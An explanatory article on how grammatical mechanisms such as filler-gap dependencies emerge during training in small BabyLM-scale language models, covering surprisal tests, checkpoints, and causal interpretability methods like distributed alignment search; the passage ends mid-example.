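# How grammatical mechanisms emerge during training in small language models trained on limited data

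## Small language models, saved checkpoints and the grammar they are tested on

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. The best-known models learn from trillions of words. Researchers also train much smaller models to study how much grammar a learner can get from text alone. They train these on 10 or 100 million words because a child hears language on roughly that scale.

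Nobody writes rules of grammar into a small language model, but a trained one will often continue "Did the teacher like" with an object such as "him", and "Who did the teacher like" with a question mark, much as an English speaker would. The network must have some internal mechanism that carries the effect of "who" across the sentence to the place where an object would otherwise stand. The question is when during training a model acquires this mechanism.

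A finished model offers little evidence of how its mechanisms formed, because it retains only the final values of its parameters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most work on the internal circuits of language models examines a single model, often at a single moment of its training, and so describes what the model computes without explaining why it learned to do so. The term "developmental interpretability" comes from a research programme outlined in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). The programme looks for abrupt transitions in training using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning based on the geometry of a model's prediction error. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applies the term to any study of how mechanisms form and change as a model trains. This broader sense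 includes research on how grammar emerges.

### How a model learns to predict

Language models process text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training penalty is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and". If the model gives "sugar" a probability of one half, the surprisal of "sugar" is 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the probability is one in a hundred, the surprisal is 4.6.

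The loss is the average surprisal over many tokens. Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. After each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Each update is called a step. The procedure never labels subjects or verbs, so a mechanism for grammar can form only because it helps predict the next token. The loss may barely change when one forms, because it averages over every kind of context.

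These networks are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of component. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 layers and about 124 million weights.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions, so "who" can affect a prediction made after "like" only through them. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the token's vector.

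Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector at that position. It then multiplies a fixed pattern, learned during training, by that number and adds the result to the vector.

Every head and every neuron adds its output to the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. Later layers read what earlier layers have added, and the model turns the final total into next-token probabilities. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular sentence. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training stops. An experimenter can therefore overwrite an activation while the model is processing a sentence and see the effect on the prediction.

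### Checkpoints, exposure and the BabyLM baseline

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. It runs like a finished model, so a researcher can repeat the same experiment on a series of checkpoints and plot the results as a curve. Drawing that curve requires a measure of how far training has gone. Exposure, the number of tokens the model has processed including repeats, is easily confused with dataset size, the amount of distinct text available to it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of reading a thousand-word article ten times, which uses one article but ten thousand words of exposure. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

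The main example comes from BabyLM, a research challenge that began in 2023 and limits how much text entrants may train on. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track 10 million. The organisers also train baseline models for entrants to beat. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes one with the GPT-2 small architecture, which the organisers trained for 10 epochs in steps of 8,192 tokens. Repeating a dataset of about 100 million tokens 10 times gives about 1 billion tokens of exposure.

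The 2025 rules called for a checkpoint every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, then every 100 million up to 1,000 million. For a Strict model, the first 19 of these 28 checkpoints fall within the first epoch, and the rest fall in later epochs, which repeat the same text. At the end of its 10 epochs, a Strict-Small model has been trained on 100 million words, as many as a Strict model after one epoch, but with only a tenth as much distinct text.

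The organisers count whitespace-separated words, and the checkpoint labels follow that count. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026), which looked for a filler-gap mechanism in this baseline, gives the same figures in tokens. Charpentier and colleagues trained another baseline, GPT-BERT, for 12,330 steps of 131,072 tokens. That is about 1.6 billion tokens for 10 epochs of the 100-million-word corpus, or about 1.6 tokens per word. If the GPT-2 baseline splits text at a similar rate, its "100M" checkpoint has processed closer to 160 million tokens. The difference between words and tokens does not affect comparisons within one training run, where every label is off by about the same factor, but it matters for comparisons with another family of models.

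In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) base the 100-million-word limit on an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the organisers rounded up. The 10-million-word limit corresponds to the first two to five years of life, though children already show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. BERT, an early transformer that now counts as small, learned from more than 3 billion words.

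The cap on repeats came later. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), which announced the 2025 edition, justified the cap on two grounds. Children do not hear the same input dozens or hundreds of times, and entrants with more computing power were gaining an advantage by training longer. The limit of ten epochs is a compromise, because it still gives a Strict model about 12 times the exposure of the child who hears the most speech in the estimate.

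The corpus loosely imitates both the kind and the amount of language a child encounters. In the 2023 version, about 56% of the words came from transcribed or scripted speech, and only 5% from speech addressed to children. The later version raised the share of child-directed speech to almost 30%.

| Source of text | 2023 corpus (million words) | 2025 corpus (million words) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 4.2 | 29 |
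| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 9.5 | 26 |
| Other children's books | 8.8 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15 |
| Standard English Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |
| Educational video subtitles | 10.2 | none |
| British National Corpus dialogue | 8.2 | 8 |
| Switchboard telephone conversations | 1.2 | 1 |

Models described as "BabyLM models" may therefore have been trained on rather different text, and a construction that is common in talk to toddlers may be several times more frequent in one corpus than in the other. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the corpus had changed again, with toxic material removed. The word limits and checkpoint schedule stayed the same.

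### The Pythia models

Researchers use Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, for comparison at larger scale. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. The eight models trained on each version processed the same text in the same order, so differences between them cannot come from the text or its order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes later additions to the family: models with 14 and 31 million weights, and several runs of some sizes from different random seeds.

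Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, close to 190 times as many as the complete BabyLM run. The standard Pile holds 334 billion tokens, so the models trained on it did not complete one epoch and saw almost entirely new text throughout training. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile went through it about one and a half times.

Step numbers are not comparable between the two model families. A Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, 256 times as many as a step of BabyLM's GPT-2 baseline. The Pythia team saved checkpoints at step 1, at each doubling up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has processed 2.1 billion tokens, more than the baseline processes in its entire training. At 1.6 tokens per word, Pythia reaches the number of tokens in the baseline's first epoch between steps 64 and 128. Only eight Pythia checkpoints, including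 the untrained model, fall within that span, compared with 19 for the baseline, so the baseline gives a much more detailed record of training on the amounts of language relevant to children.

### Three grammatical patterns

Experiments on grammar usually use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested. Three grammatical patterns recur in this research, and each links two places in a sentence that may be far apart.

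The first is the filler-gap dependency. An English object normally follows its verb, as in "The teacher liked the author." In "Who did the teacher like?" the object has moved to the front. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "like" the gap. The two must occur together. "Did the teacher like?" is ungrammatical because it has no object, and "Who did the teacher like him?" is ungrammatical because it has two.

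Wh-questions put a word such as "who" or "what" at the front. Topicalization puts an ordinary noun phrase there instead, as in "The author, the teacher liked." Parents often ask wh-questions but hardly ever use topicalization, yet many linguistic theories treat the two as instances of one abstract dependency. A learner with a single mechanism for both could apply what it learned from wh-questions to topicalization, even if it had almost never encountered topicalization.

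Grammar also limits where a gap may occur. A filler can belong to a gap in a lower clause, as in "What did the teacher think that the student broke?", but "What did the teacher leave because the student broke?" is ungrammatical. The "because" clause is an island, a structure in which a gap cannot belong to a filler outside it. A model might learn that "what" predicts a missing object later in the sentence without learning this restriction.

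Filler-gap sentences are a demanding test because local word statistics can be useless. Trott reports a study by Chang and colleagues in which, early in training, the predictions of models with about 124 million weights were closest first to the frequencies of single words, then to those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five. Even a table of five-word sequences, which predicts each word from the four before it, cannot distinguish "Did the teacher like" from "Who did the teacher like", because the last four words are identical apart from capitalization.

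Subject-verb agreement means that a verb matches its subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. A model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "is". It would still get simple sentences such as "The keys are on the table" right, so test sentences often put a noun of the other number between the subject and the verb.

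Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar environment. "No student read any books" is grammatical, but "The student read any books" is not. Having a negative word earlier in the sentence is not enough. "The teacher that no student liked read any books" is ungrammatical because "no" is inside the relative clause and cannot license "any" outside it. To test agreement, an experimenter can keep the beginning of the sentence fixed and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", only one of which is correct. But "any" is one of many words that can follow "No student read", so it is more informative to compare its probability there with its probability after "The student read".

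## Grammatical behaviour and why it does not reveal the mechanism

A language model's grammatical behaviour is a pattern in the probabilities it assigns to words. A model that reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" behaves as if it follows the rule of agreement. Researchers can measure this behaviour from the output alone. But different computations can produce the same probabilities, so behavioural tests often cannot distinguish between them.

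### Surprisal and minimal pairs

A grammatical sentence can have a low probability. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) gives the example of "splat", which is a grammatical but very unlikely way to finish "John would like to eat a freshly made". Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the two sentences are almost identical, so most of the factors other than grammar that make one unlikely also affect the other.

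The usual measure is surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the token was half as probable. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A model gets a minimal pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower total, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Guessing would score 50%. *BLiMP* (2019), a widely used collection of English minimal pairs, covers 67 types of contrast and combines the results into one overall score.

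Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a model's preference, so a preference of 0.01 bits counts the same as one of 10 bits. It also doesn't show which word in the sentence produced the preference.

### The wh-licensing test

For filler-gap dependencies, researchers often use four versions of a sentence instead of two: with or without a filler, and with or without a gap. They measure surprisal at the word that shows whether the object is missing. The values below are invented.

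| | No gap: surprisal of "him" | Gap: surprisal of "yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | "I know that the teacher liked him yesterday": 3 bits | "I know that the teacher liked yesterday" (ungrammatical): 9 bits |
| Filler | "I know who the teacher liked him yesterday" (ungrammatical): 6 bits | "I know who the teacher liked yesterday": 5 bits |

Writing S for surprisal, the wh-licensing score is:

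[S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

In the example, the score is (6 − 3) − (5 − 9) = 7 bits. The filler makes an object 3 bits more surprising and a gap 4 bits less surprising. The subtraction removes any general preference for one word over the other. If "yesterday" were 4 bits more surprising in both of its sentences, the score would still be 7.

A score can be positive even when the model has learned only half of the dependency. If the surprisal of "yesterday" stayed at 9 bits with or without a filler, the score would still be 3, even though the filler had no effect at the gap. The flip test therefore checks separately that a filler raises surprisal at an object and lowers it at a gap.

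A filler cannot belong to a gap inside an island, so it should not make that gap more expected, and the licensing score should fall towards zero. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* that the combined score can mislead here too. Their model appeared to respect islands in cleft sentences, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", but when they analysed the two halves of the score separately, it did so only where there was a gap.

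### Filler-gap tests of BabyLM models

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied these tests to four models of BabyLM scale. They trained two baselines with the GPT-2 small architecture, one on 10 million words and one on 100 million. The other two, ConcreteGPT and BabbleGPT, were entries from the 2024 BabyLM challenge. ConcreteGPT was trained on 10 million words, ordered so that concrete language came before abstract language. BabbleGPT was trained on 100 million words converted into streams of speech sounds. As a benchmark, they used the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

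The table gives the effect of a filler on surprisal when the gap is in object position, as in "They found out what the baker gave to the customer".

| Model | Change at an object (bits) | Change at a gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 10 million words | +0.33 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| ConcreteGPT, 10 million words | +0.60 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Baseline, 100 million words | +0.86 | −0.58 |
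| BabbleGPT, 100 million words | +1.21 | −0.81 (not significant) |
| Original GPT-2 | +2.60 | −2.42 |

The smaller baseline had learned at most half of the dependency. A filler raised its surprisal at an object but did not lower its surprisal at a gap. In the larger baseline, a filler did both, but the two effects add up to a licensing score of only about 1.4 bits, compared with 5.0 for the original GPT-2. BabbleGPT's licensing score was statistically significant even though its change in surprisal at the gap was not.

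The larger baseline had mixed results on islands. Moving a gap into a clause beginning with "whether" raised the model's surprisal by 0.96 bits, as it should, but moving one into an adjunct island, such as a clause beginning with "while" or "after", had no significant effect. The smaller baseline showed no significant effect for either type of island.

Different tests also gave conflicting results for the same models. In another comparison, Chang and colleagues tested whether ungrammatical versions had higher average surprisal across the embedded clause. The smaller baseline passed for "whether" islands and for sentences with too many gaps, although it had shown no significant licensing in any construction. The larger baseline narrowly failed for object gaps, which it had handled best in the other tests. Each construction had only 20 sets of sentences, so some failures may reflect real effects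 that were too small to detect.

Models look more successful when judged by minimal-pair accuracy. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words, with three random seeds for each condition, and tested them on 500 pairs of each type. Models trained on only 10 million words scored about 68% on islands. Whether a model of this size counts as having learned islands therefore depends heavily on the test used.

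### Behavioural learning curves

Scores for finished models suggest that transformers learn most of English grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) collected BLiMP results for fully trained models from 25 papers and found that all but 8 of 368 scores were above the baseline. However, models do not improve steadily toward these scores during training.

In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (2024), Bunzeck and Zarrieß tracked their own small models and models from the Pythia family during training. Accuracy on many phenomena rose quickly and then levelled off. On others it followed an S-shaped, U-shaped or erratic path, and for some contrasts even large models still assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence. An average over all of BLiMP hides these differences.

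Later studies found similar irregularities. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with the GPT-2 small architecture trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. The model's accuracy on one contrast involving reflexives rose early in training, then gradually declined and ended below chance.

*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) covers 705 checkpoints from models of five sizes, with three seeds for each size. Accuracy on most phenomena barely improved during the first 100 million tokens, then rose sharply. On several phenomena it fell before recovering. The study traced one of these declines to early training, when the models began to favour a word meaning "any" inside the noun phrase but still had no preference at the verb phrase. Accuracy depends on the whole sentence, so a change at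 one position was enough to lower it.

Vocabulary growth may also account for part of a rise in grammatical scores. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that, in models that split text into word fragments, word-learning scores correlated strongly with scores on more than half of the BLiMP phenomena. The correlation was much weaker in models that read one character at a time.

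Chang and colleagues found instability when they trained their baselines for longer. They had stopped training the original 100-million-word model after five or six epochs, when its predictions on held-out text no longer improved. A version trained for 15 epochs no longer showed significant licensing for object gaps, and one trained for 20 epochs showed it on only one of the two surprisal measures. These were separate pretraining runs of fixed length, so the differences may partly reflect variation between runs and are weaker evidence of forgetting than a series of checkpoints from one run would be.

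### Retraining tests of shared knowledge

Researchers can also use behavioural tests to investigate whether a model treats different constructions as instances of one dependency. They add examples of one construction to the training text, retrain the model and test it on another construction. If both depend on the same mechanism, training on one should improve performance on the other.

Howitt and colleagues tried this with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running memory forward. The original model, trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, showed the basic filler-gap pattern in wh-questions, clefts and "tough" sentences such as "These snacks are tough to buy here", but not in topicalization. The researchers added 864 grammatical sentences from the cleft experiment, half with a gap, to the roughly 3 million existing ones and retrained the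 model from scratch.

Results for topicalization did not improve. Results for islands improved in clefts but got worse in "tough" sentences, where, after retraining, a filler affected a gap inside an island as much as it affected a gap in a simple sentence. Howitt and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from superficial similarities between the two constructions.

They then added 864 topicalization sentences instead. Even training directly on the construction only partly worked. The filler now affected surprisal at a gap, but the model still assigned "the cheese" lower surprisal in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". A model that had fully learned the dependency would show the opposite.

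Lan and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a transformer trained on Wikipedia. They tested two rare constructions in which one gap makes another acceptable. In a parasitic gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", a gap inside an island is acceptable because a second gap follows "annoy". Across-the-board movement leaves a gap in both halves of a coordination, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". The researchers added 200 sentences, structurally simpler than the test items, to the training data and retrained the model once.

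The main measure was the share of test sets in which a filler increased the model's preference for a gap over an object. It rose from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement and from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps.

Lan and colleagues retrained models with added examples of particular constructions, and found that a model can extend a few examples to more complicated sentences of the same kind. Howitt and colleagues tested whether retraining also improved other constructions, and found no consistent transfer. Desai and Nair describe this evidence as mixed, but the two studies measured different kinds of generalisation, and both results would be expected from a model that learns each construction separately.

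Chang and colleagues added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses to each BabyLM corpus and retrained the models, but the results improved only slightly. The larger baseline then passed the flip test for adjunct islands, including the island comparison it had failed before, but its licensing scores still did not show the constraint. The smaller corpus already contained 4,145 sentences of this type and the larger one 20,115, so the additions were increases of only about 2% and 0.5%. None of the new sentences contained a filler-gap dependency, which limited what the models could learn from them about where gaps are allowed.

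Two constructions may share a mechanism even if training on one does not improve the model's performance on the other. Retraining produces a new model, and a few hundred sentences built from one template may encourage it to learn that template separately. If performance does improve, the cause could be a shared mechanism or shared words and word order, since constructions that have the first in common often have the others too.

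### Shortcuts and information that does not decide the output

A model can produce the correct output by a shortcut. Yang and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which uses only sequences of up to five words, and it scored between 56% and 72% on islands, depending on the training text. One of their pairs contrasts "What did the girl see that he likes?" with the ungrammatical "What did the girl see whether he likes?" A model can get this right just because "see that" is more common than "see whether". On yes/no questions containing a relative clause, the 5-gram model trained on 100 million words of largely child-oriented text outscored the corresponding transformer, by 57.5% to 51.9%.

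The four-sentence licensing test blocks shortcuts based on such neighbouring words, because the words around the gap stay the same whether or not there is a filler. But Lan and colleagues note that a model could still pass their version by learning that "who" anywhere in a sentence makes "soon" more likely and "you" less likely, without representing a gap.

The computation behind a correct answer may also change during training. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models at first resemble a "bag of words" model, which uses the nearby preceding words but ignores their order. They then move towards predictions based on word sequences, and later seem more sensitive to structure. A model that gets a sentence right at two checkpoints may therefore rely on word association at one and on grammar at the other. Internal circuits can also change while behaviour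 stays stable.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model has relevant information that does not yet determine its output. In the invented example above, suppose that the surprisal of "yesterday" is 4 bits higher in both of its sentences. The filler has the same effect as before, but after "who" the surprisal is now 6 bits for "him" and 9 for "yesterday", so the model prefers the ungrammatical continuation. The retrained model of Lan and colleagues behaved much like this on parasitic gaps. A filler increased its preference for a gap in 65.5% of the test sets, but after a filler it preferred the gap to an object in only 5.3%.

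In that case the licensing comparison could still detect the filler's influence. But if the activations differed between sentences with and without a filler and later layers did not use the difference, no test of the output would detect it. Desai and Nair therefore looked for shared structure by intervening on the activations.

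## How a causal mechanism is measured inside a model

A claim that a model has a mechanism for filler-gap dependencies can be weak or strong. The weakest claim is that the model's activations differ systematically between sentences with and without a filler, which researchers test by probing. They use intervention to test the stronger claim that later layers also use this difference to predict the next word. The strongest claim also identifies the attention heads and neurons that carry the information from one place to another, and researchers test it with circuit analysis.

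### Probing, intervention and circuit analysis

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To test for fillers, a researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each by whether its sentence has a filler, and trains the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If a probe labels new sentences accurately, the activations contain the information, but the model's later computation may not use it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) make this point in *CausalGym*, which compares methods for finding grammatical features.

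An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on a source sentence, such as "Who did the teacher like", and saves one of its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a base sentence, "Did the teacher like", replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the model now predicts a question mark instead of "him", the replaced activation has a causal effect on the prediction.

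Circuit analysis traces the route the information takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, summarise a well-known example from GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the position of the repeated name, "John", into the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use this information to attend to the other name, "Mary", and copy that name to the end of the sentence.

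Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, trace subject-verb agreement to single neurons. They first estimate each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's preference for the correct verb is to that activation. They treat high-scoring neurons only as candidates and test them by intervention. To test whether a neuron acts through a particular attention head, they intervene on the neuron twice, the second time holding fixed what the head takes from the neuron's position. Any part of the effect that disappears the second time must have passed through the head.

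### One-dimensional distributed alignment search

Replacing the whole activation at "like" is imprecise, because the vector encodes much more than the presence of a filler. Replacing only a few of its numbers may not work either, because a feature can be spread across many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve this problem. DAS learns a direction in activation space and swaps only the activation's value along that direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers in the vector.

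Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that saw two pairs of objects and judged whether the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When they searched for groups of neurons that stored the two comparisons, the best interchange interventions gave the expected output 60% of the time. With DAS the figure reached 100%.

The original method can learn several dimensions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many to use. Arora and colleagues use only one dimension, as do Desai and Nair. One should be enough for a feature with two values, such as whether a filler is present.

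The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position. Sentences can differ in length, so they match positions by role, pairing the verb of one sentence with the verb of the other. Desai and Nair tested all 12 layers of the BabyLM baseline at six positions, which required 72 separate directions for each set of training sentences.

Let h_base and h_source be the two activations at the chosen place, and let a be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The intervention replaces h_base with:

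h_new = h_base + a aᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The term aᵀ(h_source − h_base) is a single number, the difference between the two activations along a. Multiplying a by this number gives the vector to add to h_base. The new activation has the source's value along a and keeps the base's value in every direction perpendicular to a.

An invented example with two-number activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose h_base is (1, 2), h_source is (8, 3) and a is (0.6, 0.8).

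- The difference between the activations is (7, 1).
- Its length along a is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.
- The vector to add is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).
- The new activation is (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6).

The base activation had the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along a. The new activation has the value 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, the same as the source. Both the base and the new activation have the value 0.4 along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction at right angles to a. Swapping only the first number would have given (8, 2). That would have changed the value along a by 4.2 instead of 5, and the value at right angles by −5.6, a large change unrelated to the feature.

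DAS finds the direction a by training. It starts with a random direction, applies the intervention to a batch of sentence pairs and measures the surprisal of the source sentence's continuation, in this case the question mark. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts a to lower that surprisal, while the model's weights stay frozen. Desai and Nair used 80 updates of 25 pairs each for every layer and position. The researcher then tests the trained direction on pairs that were not in the training set.

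### The log odds-ratio

The log odds-ratio, or ODDS, measures how far an intervention moves the model's preference from the base sentence's continuation to the source sentence's continuation. For the example with "him" and a question mark, it is:

ODDS = log [P("him") / P("?")] without the intervention + log [P("?") / P("him")] with the intervention

All four probabilities come from running the model on the base sentence. Suppose the model originally gives "him" a probability of 20% and the question mark 1%, and the intervention changes these to 2% and 30%. Then ODDS is log 20 + log 15, or 3.0 + 2.7 = 5.7 in natural logarithms, which means the odds have shifted by a factor of 300. A value of zero means the intervention had no effect on the model's original preference, and a negative value means it strengthened it.

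ODDS can be large even when the prediction does not change. If "him" starts at 50% and the question mark at 0.1%, and the intervention changes these to 20% and 12%, ODDS is again 5.7, but "him" is still more likely. Geiger and colleagues use a stricter measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions that produce the expected output. It would count only the first of these two cases as a success.

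### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues score heads and neurons on two scales, both based on the agreement gap, G. For a base sentence such as "The key to the cabinet" and its source sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", G is log [P("is") / P("are")], computed separately for each sentence and averaged over many such pairs. In a model that has learned agreement, G is positive on base sentences (G_base) and negative on source sentences (G_source).

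Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the researchers ablate a component, which here means replacing its activation with its average over many sentences:

Necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves towards its value on the source sentence when they replace the component's activation with its value on that sentence:

Sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

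Suppose G_base is 3 and G_source is −3. If ablating a head reduces the gap to 0.6, its necessity is 2.4 / 3, or 80%. If swapping the head's activation moves the gap to −1, its sufficiency is 4 / 6, or 67%.

A component's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components, normally inactive, sometimes take over when an experimenter disables another component, so a head that the model normally relies on can have low necessity. A component that helps the model predict verbs of any kind might be necessary but not sufficient. Ablating it would shrink the gap, but swapping its activation would have no effect if that activation were the same for "key" and "keys".

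Other researchers test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning the model still performs the task when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because it is hard to define what lies outside a single component.

The numerator of the sufficiency formula is the average ODDS of the swap. Dividing it by G_base − G_source compares the swap's effect with the effect of changing the sentence itself, so 100% means the two are equal. ODDS alone has no such reference point, and it can rise just because a model becomes more confident. DAS also involves only a swap, so a high ODDS is evidence that a direction is sufficient to change the prediction, but does not show that the model needs it.

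### The CausalGym benchmark

Arora and colleagues established the procedure that Desai and Nair later followed. They turned SyntaxGym, an existing collection of grammatical tests, into templates for generating sentence pairs, and added one task to make 29. Both members of each pair have a grammatical continuation. In one filler-gap task, "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" should be followed by a word such as "him". With "who" in place of "that", the sentence should end there, so the expected token is a full stop. Each task had 400 pairs for training and another 100 for testing.

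The benchmark compares seven ways of choosing the direction a, all with the same one-dimensional update. Only DAS uses the model's output to choose the direction. Linear probing uses the weights of a linear probe. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class of sentences from that of the other, and linear discriminant analysis adjusts this difference for variation within the classes. Two methods ignore the class labels. Principal component analysis takes the direction in which activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. A random direction serves as a baseline.

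Arora and colleagues applied each method to the residual stream after every layer. Information from early in a sentence can reach the output only if it is present at some position in the residual stream at every layer. They therefore calculated the overall ODDS by taking the largest effect at any position in each layer and averaging these values across layers.

DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it trains the direction to produce the change that ODDS measures. To find out how much of its score came from this advantage, the researchers added control tasks with arbitrary labels, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's work on probes. In a task where the real continuations are "he" and "she", the control replaces them with "dog" and "give". The model should have no existing connection between the sentences and these words, so a method that still produces a large effect is creating the connection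 itself. Selectivity is the ODDS on the real task minus the ODDS on the control task.

The table gives averages over all tasks for the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison.

| Method | ODDS, 14M weights | Selectivity, 14M | ODDS, 6.9B weights | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
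| k-means | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS produces by far the largest effects, but much of its lead disappears after the control. Its selectivity is a little under half its ODDS in the smallest model and only a quarter in the largest. From the smallest model to the largest, its ODDS rises by a factor of 2.5 but its selectivity by only about a third, so comparing the models by ODDS alone would greatly overestimate the difference. Probes have higher selectivity than DAS in every model with 160 million weights or more. At 70 million, about the size of the BabyLM baseline, the two methods are almost level.

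The control keeps the same division of the sentences into two classes and changes only the words the model has to predict, so it measures how easily DAS can attach a real distinction in the input to an unrelated output. Some of this effect may depend on a genuine representation of the grammatical feature, so subtracting it could make selectivity understate what the model has learned.

A second check is to run DAS on an untrained model. In a study of Pythia checkpoints, Arora and colleagues found causal effects even in the newly initialised model. They report that *Interpretability at Scale* had found the same with Boundless DAS. An untrained network has no grammar, but its activations still differ between "that" and "who", and its random weights turn changes in activation into changes in output. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find a direction that happens to change the output as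 intended.

In their first experiments, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise accuracy above the 50% expected by chance in small random networks, but accuracy increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the chance-level result as reassurance that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The findings are less reassuring for language models, whose activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

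A better baseline for DAS is therefore the score it achieves on an untrained copy of the same model or on a control task. An ODDS of zero is the wrong baseline, and so is the score of a random direction, which has not been optimised. Desai and Nair instead use thresholds based on CausalGym. They take values near 0 to indicate little or no effect, values of 3 to 6 emerging to moderate structure, and values above 8 a strong mechanism. These thresholds are easier to reach on their measure, because they report the maximum across layers, whereas CausalGym's figures are averages across layers.

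### The dispute over misleading directions

An intervention can change a model's output in the expected way without revealing how the model normally produces that output. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns the number it is given. It has three hidden units. The first holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output with a weight of 2 but is always zero. The third holds the input and passes it to the output, so it alone produces the network's result.

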